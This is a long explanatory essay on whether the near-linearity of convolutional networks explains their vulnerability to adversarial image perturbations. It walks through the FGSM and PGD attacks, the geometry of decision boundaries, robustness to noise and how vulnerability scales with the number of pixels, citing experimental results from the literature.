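# Does linearity explain why convolutional networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

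## What is being explained, and in what sense is a convolutional network linear?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. A convolutional network (CNN) is an image classifier whose layers apply the same small filters at every position. An attacker can take a photograph that a CNN labels correctly and alter the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they altered a set of ordinary photographs until AlexNet, a leading CNN of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

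Every classifier makes mistakes, but adversarial examples need explaining because they lie so close to correctly classified images and are so hard to find by chance. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought two small classifiers to 0% accuracy with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on none of the same images.

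Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly in a space of very many dimensions. Whether this linear explanation is right depends a good deal on what "linear" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

### How small is a small change?

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct class and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition. The perturbed image $x+\delta$ is adversarial if the network's top class for it is not $y$, and if

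$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The bound $\epsilon$ (epsilon) limits the size of the perturbation, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The two norms that matter most are the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the 2-norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Two perturbations with similar 2-norms can have very different max norms. A colour photograph of a panda, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, gives a perturbation with a max norm of about 0.004 and a 2-norm of about 1.5. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives a similar 2-norm, about 1.7, but a max norm of 1. An attacker working under a max-norm bound may therefore change every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than the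 bound. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another CNN, in this way with $\epsilon = 0.007$, which on that network's input scale is the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound on perturbations is 8/255 in the max norm. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the bound causes an error. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues list a normally trained CNN that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%. The standard defence is adversarial training, which is training on perturbed images that are recomputed against the current network. Mądry, Makelov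 and colleagues (2017) used it to reach about 46% in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A 2023 network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison reaches 71.07%.

### What the layers do

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier is a convenient example because it is small. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and a final layer with one output per digit.

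A filter is a small grid of weights. The convolutional layer lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and then repeats this with the same weights at the next position:

$$z(p) = b + \sum_i w_i\, x(p+i).$$

Apart from the bias, this is a linear operation. Double the image and the output doubles; add two images and their outputs add. One can write the whole layer as multiplication by a single large matrix, as Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, do. (With the bias the operation is strictly "affine". Most authors say "linear" anyway.)

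The next operation is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces every negative number with zero. It is not linear, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(3)=3$ while $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2+3)=1$.

Pooling then shrinks the grid of values. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, is also non-linear, whereas average pooling is linear because it takes the mean. A fully connected layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs and usually applies a ReLU to each sum. The final layer computes the logits, which are weighted sums used as the raw scores of the classes. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It is non-linear too, but it never changes which class scores highest, so the logits are enough to determine whether the network errs.

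### Margin, gradient and two attacks

The margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x).$$

The network classifies an image correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. When the margin is zero, the image is on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. The attacker's task is to push $m$ below zero with a perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$.

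To do so the attacker needs to know which way to move each pixel. The input gradient supplies this. It lists the rate at which a logit, or the loss $L$ (the measure of error that training reduces), changes as each pixel changes, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

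The formula keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the max-norm bound increases the loss more than the FGSM perturbation does.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

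$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon = 0.3$.

### Four things "linear" can mean

Convolutional networks are not globally linear, meaning that they do not apply one linear function to the pixels of every image. If one removed the ReLUs and replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the layers would multiply together into a single matrix and depth would add nothing. The network would also be less accurate. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the best linear classifier got 7.4% of test digits wrong, against 1.54% for a network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues never claimed global linearity, but wrote of non-linear models that are "too linear to resist linear adversarial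 perturbation".

A ReLU network is, however, exactly linear within small regions. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, each acts as multiplication by 1 or by 0, and the matrix of input gradients of all the logits is a plain product,

$$J(x) = W^{L}\,\Phi^{L-1}\,W^{L-1}\cdots \Phi^{1}\,W^{1},$$

where the $W$ are the layers' weight matrices and the $\Phi$ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe how the inputs that share one pattern of ones and zeros form a linear region, on which the slope is constant. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, count CNNs and residual networks among the networks of this type. Max-pooling fits as well, though it adds further edges between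 regions, which is why they suggest average pooling to anyone who wants to keep track of the regions.

These regions are tiny. In a normally trained, fully connected MNIST network, Lee and colleagues found a median 2-norm distance of about 0.0006 from a test image to the edge of its region, and no two of the 10,000 test images were in the same region. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured the average distance to the edge in similar networks throughout training. Multiplied by the number of neurons, it was between 0.4 and 1.5.

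An attack with a max-norm bound of 0.3 on 784 pixels can have a 2-norm of up to 8.4, about 14,000 times the median distance to the nearest edge. An attack will rarely head straight for that edge, but even a random direction pointing roughly towards it would typically reach it after a distance of about 0.02. An attack of this size therefore almost certainly crosses a great many regions, and exact linearity inside the first one guarantees almost nothing about the network's behaviour where the attack ends. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) draws the same conclusion for normally trained networks. Neither set of distances comes from a CNN, but CNNs usually have many more neurons, which would make their regions even smaller if Hanin and Rolnick's rule carried over.

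What bears on an attack is local linearity: how closely the network follows its tangent, the straight-line prediction from its gradient, over the distance that the attack moves. Writing $f$ for the vector of logits, the claim is that

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta \quad \text{for perturbations up to size } \epsilon .$$

How well a tangent approximates a ReLU network outside its own linear region depends on how much the slope changes between regions. Hanin and Rolnick discuss a ReLU network with only $3n+4$ neurons that computes a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth. The function is exactly linear on each side of each tooth, but the tangent there does not predict the function's value three teeth away. A function could also have thousands of pieces with nearly equal slopes, and then the tangent would be a good approximation across all of them. In Roth and colleagues' analysis, the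 tangent is exact inside a region and remains a good approximation much further out as long as $J$ stays roughly constant.

A network can be locally linear without having any linear regions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies CNNs with random weights and smooth activation functions, which exclude the ReLU. It proves that, under mild conditions on depth and width, one short gradient step flips the output with probability at least 0.95. The core of the proof is a bound on how much the gradient can change over the distance required. The theorem covers untrained networks with two output classes, so it does not show what training does.

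Lastly, people call CNNs linear because their layers contain linear operators. Daniely and Mehalel describe a convolutional layer this way "when putting aside the activation". This is true of every CNN by construction, so it explains very little on its own. The network with 0% robust accuracy and the one with 71.07% both consist largely of convolutions.

The linear explanation requires local linearity, meaning that the network is approximately linear near a given input. Goodfellow and colleagues applied their argument even to sigmoid networks, which have no exactly linear regions, because they held that practitioners tune these networks to stay in their nearly linear range. Their attack also relies on the gradient at an input remaining approximately correct a distance $\epsilon$ away.

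Local linearity alone does not explain the vulnerability. As Lee and colleagues point out, a stable gradient can be large or small. A function that is flat around every image is linear there and robust. The linear explanation therefore also requires that many tiny pixel changes, all moving the output in the same direction, add up to more than the margin.

### Rival explanations and what each predicts

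Researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial vulnerability, according to Salvatore and colleagues and to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). Most proposed explanations fall into four families, each of which makes at least one falsifiable prediction.

- The linear explanation predicts that one gradient step finds nearly all the errors that many steps find. It also predicts that purely linear classifiers suffer from adversarial examples.
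- Curvature explanations hold that the gradient, or the direction of the decision boundary, turns within the distance $\epsilon$ and brings errors closer than the tangent would suggest. (Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 picture of adversarial "pockets" is an early relative.) If so, straightening a network while leaving the size of its gradients alone should push the errors further away.
- Data explanations locate the cause in the training images, which contain non-robust features: patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network that learned from such patterns alone should then do better than chance on ordinary, unaltered images.
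- On the stored-features account, networks hold more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This is superposition. Reducing the overlap should make a network more robust even when the training data stay the same. Gorton and Lewis report this result in toy models. In ResNet18, a standard CNN, they tested the reverse direction, and found that adversarial training changes the superposition.

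The families can overlap, since a network might learn non-robust features from the data and respond to them linearly.

PGD can beat FGSM even on an exactly linear network, so its advantage is weaker evidence against the linear explanation's one-step prediction than it seems. In an early result, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Salvatore and colleagues still treat the advantage of PGD as a sign that local non-linearity matters. But with ten classes, the gradient of the loss combines the directions towards nine wrong answers, and the result need not be the best direction towards any of them. Roth and colleagues also argue that repeated steps converge on the direction to which the network is most sensitive, while a single step generally falls short of it even where the network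 is exactly linear. A fairer test would try one step for each wrong class $j$, along the sign of the gradient of $z_j - z_y$. On an exactly linear network, at least one of those nine steps would produce an adversarial example whenever the max-norm bound permits one.

The prediction about linear classifiers has fared better. One of the two classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy was purely linear. This took an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. So linearity can be sufficient for adversarial examples. Whether it produces them in a CNN is a harder question because, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted, a network with hidden layers, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels.

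## How can many tiny changes add up to a large one?

If a network is nearly linear around an image, its response to a perturbation is a sum with one term per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues start from the simplest case, a linear classifier that gives the image $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each pixel value, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ gives

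$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta ,$$

so the score changes by $w\cdot\eta=\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. Under a max-norm bound, each $\eta_i$ can be anything between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the choice at one pixel doesn't restrict the choice at another. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves a pixel up by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and down by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. This is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it changes the score by

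$$w\cdot\eta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i| = \epsilon m n ,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the mean absolute weight (a single number here, not the margin $m(x)$). To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the mean absolute weight is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. An average pixel then contributes only 0.005 to the change in the score, but together the pixels contribute 3.92. If softmax or its two-class equivalent turns the score into a probability, this change is enough to lower the correct class's probability from 88% to about 13%.

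The bound $\epsilon$ does not depend on the size of the image, but $\epsilon mn$ grows in proportion to $n$ if $m$ stays the same. The margin may grow with $n$ too, so this alone does not show that larger images are easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear classifier responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights, even if that part is faint and the rest is strong. They also point out that a classifier should ignore a perturbation if the change to every pixel is too small for an 8-bit image file to record, but a linear classifier with enough inputs may still respond to it.

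### The test on 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they perturbed the images with FGSM at $\epsilon=0.25$, it misclassified 99%.

Here the gradient of the loss always points along $w$ or directly against it, so the attack adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7. This lowers the score in favour of the correct class by the same amount, $\epsilon mn$, on every digit. An error rate of 99% therefore means that $\epsilon mn$ was larger than this score for 99% of the digits. The algebra holds for any linear classifier, but training could have produced weights too small, or margins too wide, for the sum to matter. The pattern is a grid of plus and minus signs with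 no recognisable connection to the shapes of a 3 and a 7.

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, though, and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can easily read the altered digits. Still, the test shows that many moderate changes add up. Invisible perturbations, like the one in the panda example, need either many more pixels or narrower margins.

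### Why random noise mostly cancels

One can easily misread the argument as a claim that any faint noise, spread over enough pixels, adds up to a large change. It doesn't. If each pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, about half of the moves raise the score and half lower it. The expected total is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\,.$$

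Only noise whose signs match those of the weights accumulates in full.

Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Random noise then typically changes the score by $\epsilon s\sqrt n$. The mean absolute value of a weight is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$, so the aligned perturbation changes the score by $\epsilon sn\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ times as much as random noise does.

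| Input | Pixel values $n$ | Typical random change, in units of $\epsilon s$ | Aligned change, in units of $\epsilon s$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 626 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 | 2,451 | 44 |
| Photograph, 224 pixels a side | 150,528 | 388 | 120,104 | 310 |

Both perturbations change every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ and differ only in their signs, so they have the same max norm and the same 2-norm.

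The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If a perturbation matches the signs of the weights at 55% of the pixels, chosen without regard to the size of the weights, the expected change is 10% of the aligned maximum. For the largest images in the table, that is still 31 times the typical effect of random noise. On the linear view, a direction therefore only needs a positive dot product with the gradient to work at a large enough $\epsilon$. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial examples to fill broad regions and to carry over between networks with similar weights.

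Gaussian weights are an idealisation. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It reaches its maximum, $\sqrt n$, when all the weights have the same absolute value, and falls to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero weight. An attacker therefore gains little from combining many small changes if the classifier relies on only a few pixels.

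### Training on noise

Because random changes mostly cancel, training on random noise should do little to protect against an attack. Suppose that a linear classifier with 784 Gaussian weights has a margin exactly as large as the aligned change, so that a slightly stronger attack would succeed. Random noise of the same size per pixel would need to have about 22 times its typical effect to cross the boundary. Fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{100}$ would do so, which leaves training with almost no errors to correct.

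Goodfellow and colleagues ran this control on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. They trained one network on images with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.3%. A second network, trained with noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, misclassified 90.4%, with an average confidence of 97.8%. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%, and one trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

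The result fits aligned accumulation well, but it would also fit any other explanation in which harmful directions are rare, including one in which the network is strongly curved along a few of them. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how far away the errors are in random directions and in the worst direction, and comparing those distances with the ones for a flat decision boundary.

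### How much further must random noise go?

Distances are easiest to treat in the 2-norm, where the shortest path from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary runs along $w$, for a distance $r$. A step in a random direction typically moves only about $1/\sqrt n$ of its length along $w$, so a random perturbation has to be about $\sqrt n\,r$ long to reach the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this result in *Robustness of classifiers*, where they write it as a factor of $\sqrt d$. They also extended it to an attacker who can use only $k$ randomly chosen directions but can look for the best combination of them. The required length is then about $r\sqrt{n/k}$. With 1% of the directions available, the attack needs to be only ten times as long as the unrestricted one, which may still be too faint to see. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation only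 from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

For non-linear classifiers, the theorem holds only if the decision boundary has low curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature at a point on the boundary by the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The smallest such ball anywhere along the boundary between two classes must have a radius of at least $5n/k$ times the distance $r$. This minimum is 500 times $r$ for an attacker with 1% of the directions. For a single random direction and an image of 150,528 values, it is more than 750,000 times $r$, which requires a very flat boundary.

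They then measured the ratio on four CNNs, using 1,000 images for each. Two were versions of LeNet, a small early design, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The others were VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the directions available, the attacks were on average between 4% and 10% longer than $r\sqrt{n/k}$. In two-dimensional slices, the boundary also looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of different classes met. Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate the full curvature in so many dimensions. In one slice, it was low enough to satisfy the theorem for 0.1% of the directions, but the condition for purely random noise is considerably stricter.

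In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018), Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi extended the $\sqrt n$ factor to several other kinds of noise, including noise bounded in the max norm. For linear classifiers, their result requires randomly chosen weights. Some condition on the weights is necessary because a classifier that depends on a single pixel has almost no gap between random and worst-case noise under the max norm.

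These measurements support only one part of the linear explanation, that the boundary is flat. A flat boundary does not require a linear score, since $(w\cdot x)^3$ is zero at exactly the same images as $w\cdot x$. Also, $\sqrt n$ is a ratio, so it does not explain the size of $r$ itself. A classifier whose boundary was flat and very far from every image would have the same ratio but no adversarial examples small enough to matter. Fawzi and colleagues call the result a "blessing of dimensionality" because, for a fixed $r$, the classifier tolerates more random noise as the number of pixels grows.

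### Predicting the attack from errors in noise

A flat boundary also makes it possible to calculate $r$ from a network's mistakes on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. The noise then crosses a flat boundary at distance $r$ with probability $\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, which gives

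$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$, or 5.54, which is more than twenty times that distance. In three dimensions the typical length would be only 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. So in high dimensions, a modest error rate under heavy noise implies an error very close to the clean image.

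Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line for a linear classifier. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the test images as one should expect from the errors in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary.

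The agreement is only approximate. Adversarial training raised the distance to the nearest error more than it raised the tolerable noise level, while training on Gaussian noise raised the noise level more. If the boundary were perfectly flat, the two would rise in proportion. The mismatch can be larger for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise produced the answer "miniature poodle" predicted an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

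For images that already contain noise, a related conclusion holds whatever the shape of the boundary. Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the shapes of sets. If noise produces errors with probability $\mu$ (below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. At a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary keeps errors as far from these noisy images as possible, and bending it could only bring them closer. The inequality does not apply to the clean image at the centre, which could in principle be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are.

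This makes flatness seem less likely to be the cause of the vulnerability. The formula shows how one weakness follows from another, but not why a network errs on 1% of images under noise that people can easily see through. The linear explanation must also account for these errors, since it has to explain why margins are small compared with $\epsilon mn$.

One network in the study did not fit the formula at all. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier resists small perturbations, yet in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for a normally trained network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold its input, as earlier researchers had noticed. On a digit made almost entirely of black and white pixels, a threshold removes small changes to each pixel before they can add up, but it does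 not remove larger noise. This is good evidence that breaking linearity early in a network can stop small changes from accumulating, though this method depends on images with hardly any grey.

### Stable in noise, fragile under attack

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that is highly accurate, stable in noise and vulnerable to attack. The model has two classes of points, each filling a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary halfway between the centres. The centres are 0.1 apart, so each is 0.05 from the boundary.

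In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any given plane through its centre, so even at this spacing the two balls share almost none of their volume. If the points fill the balls evenly, the classifier mislabels fewer than two in a million, but a well-chosen perturbation of length 0.1 makes it mislabel all but about two in a million. A random perturbation of length 1 changes the answer for only about one point in 5,000. The gradient gives the best attack direction exactly, and a perturbation that works on one point usually works on others of the same class.

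The gap depends on the points keeping a small but fixed distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also considered two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. In that case, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks as the dimension grows, at the same rate as the effect of random noise, so noise still reveals the vulnerability in any number of dimensions. They also proved versions of their main results for boundaries with limited warping. Therefore, although a linear classifier would be stable under random noise and vulnerable to attack, a classifier with both properties is not necessarily linear.

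Their experiments used CNNs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. Except on ImageNet, each network separated only two classes. For every image, they looked for the shortest successful attack along the gradient, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to five or ten times as long. The table gives results on test images. For the two-class networks, these are medians over several pairs of classes.

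| Images and network | Pixel values | Images open to attack | Of these, changed by random noise at 5 times the length | At 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not computed | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not computed | 1.4% |

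The low figures are more impressive because an image counts as changed if even one of the 2,000 perturbations altered the answer. Random noise is also far less effective on the largest images, as the $\sqrt n$ factor would suggest, but the networks and tasks differ too.

However, the numbers do not fit a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation ten times as long as the attack would cross a flat boundary about once in 67 million tries. With 2,000 tries per image, noise should have changed the classification of about 0.003% of the images, but it changed 40.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, noise changed fewer classifications than it would have with a flat boundary. About five of the 2,000 perturbations per image should have crossed the boundary, so noise should have changed the classification of more than 99% of the images, but it changed 57.4%.

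Part of the CIFAR-10 discrepancy may come from the attack. Sutton and colleagues searched only along the direction of the gradient at the original image, and a shorter attack may have existed in another direction. If the nearest error were typically at about 60% of the recorded distance, noise would change roughly the observed share of images. But in an exactly linear two-class network, the gradient already points along the shortest path, so a much shorter attack in another direction would mean the network wasn't linear. A shorter distance to the nearest error would also make the Fashion-MNIST result harder to explain. The boundary may be nearly flat close to an image, as Fawzi and colleagues' measurements suggest, but it can't be one flat surface out to ten times the distance of the attack.

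Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on random noise. This barely changed the share of images open to attack, and heavy noise reduced accuracy considerably. Ford and colleagues, however, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness. The two results are compatible because Sutton and colleagues counted an image as open to attack if any perturbation they tried, up to a 2-norm of 5, changed the network's answer. Noise training could double the distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.4, an improvement by Ford and colleagues' measure, without changing that count.

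## Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that extra pixels don't necessarily help the attacker, even though $\epsilon mn$ grows with $n$. The attack changes the score by $w\cdot\eta$, but the score itself, $w\cdot x$, is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If the weights and the pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, both sums grow in proportion to $n$ and their ratio stays constant. The ratio matters because the attacker has to overturn the original score.

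In one artificial example, extra pixels do not make a classifier more vulnerable. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, which changes each pixel there by 0.5 at any resolution.

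Tanay and Griffin's more realistic test used the handwritten 3s and 7s again. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, added a little random noise to every pixel at both sizes, and trained a support vector machine (a linear classifier that looks for the widest margin) on each set. Both classifiers got 2.7% of the unaltered digits wrong. Raising the error to 99% took a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones, which is a typical change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155 respectively. The change needed at each pixel therefore fell by 6% when the number of pixels grew 51-fold.

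### How steep is the loss?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) reached a different answer for neural networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They begin with the tangent. If the loss follows its gradient over the distance that the attack moves, the worst perturbation within the bound raises it by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_* .$$

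Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest first-order increase that a perturbation of size 1 can produce for a given gradient. For an attack bounded in the max norm, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, since the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount allowed. For an attack bounded in the 2-norm, it is the gradient's ordinary length. For the score of a linear classifier, the max-norm version gives $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $\epsilon mn$ again.

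Goodfellow and colleagues held the mean absolute weight $m$ fixed as $n$ grew, but standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as $n$ grows. A unit that adds up $n$ inputs with random weights of variance $v$ has an output whose variance is proportional to $nv$, so with a fixed $v$ the signal would grow at every wide layer. To prevent this, standard initialisation makes $v$ inversely proportional to $n$, and a typical weight is then proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The sum of the absolute weights is proportional to $n/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$, so the damage from an aligned perturbation grows as $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ ($\sqrt d$ in the notation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues). The damage also grows as $\sqrt n$ for attacks bounded in the 2-norm, because the length of the gradient doesn't depend on $n$ but a perturbation with a fixed change per pixel has a length proportional to $\sqrt n$.

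Smaller weights don't answer Tanay and Griffin's argument, though, because multiplying every weight of a linear classifier by the same constant doesn't change its decisions. The change in the score still has to be compared with $w\cdot x$. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so the terms of $w\cdot x$ mostly cancel, and with standard initialisation the score stays about the same size however large the image is. The aligned change grows as $\sqrt n$, so its ratio to the score does too. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers had learned weights that resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and with such weights the terms of $w\cdot x$ reinforce one another instead of cancelling.

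### From one unit to a convolutional network

The argument does not apply directly to CNNs, because a 3-by-3 filter on three colour channels has 27 inputs at every image size, so its initial weights do not shrink as the image grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\sqrt n$ law still holds for CNNs.

The slope of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from the pixel to the logit, where each path on which no ReLU outputs zero contributes the product of its weights. Under random weights, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the average squared slope is the sum of their average squares. In each of these averages, a weight into a unit with $k$ inputs contributes a factor of $2/k$, and a ReLU contributes $1/2$ because it blocks its input half the time, which leaves $1/k$ per step. The product of these factors along a path is the probability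 that a random walk takes that path if it starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing evenly among the inputs of each unit it reaches. If the network treats all $n$ pixels alike, the walk ends at each of them with probability $1/n$, so the average squared slope at one pixel is proportional to $1/n$. The typical slope is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and the sum of the absolute slopes to $\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of layers.

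The resulting corollary covers any stack of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, including convolutions that skip positions to shrink the grid. It assumes that

- weights have mean zero and variance $2/k$, and are uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers;
- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is nearly true of CNNs except at the edges of the image.

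The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the same principles to apply. A more serious limit is that training breaks the theorem's assumptions about the weights, so the law still has to be tested on trained networks.

### The 2019 experiments

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first trained many CNNs of the same design on CIFAR-10. They trained some with a penalty on large gradients and others on images perturbed by one-step attacks or PGD, varying the strength of the penalty or perturbation. They then attacked each network with PGD, limiting the change per pixel to 0.5% of the brightness range. The average size of the loss gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, and networks trained by different methods fell on nearly the same curve. Changing the attack had a large effect on how vulnerable the networks appeared, but hardly altered the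 relation between gradient size and vulnerability.

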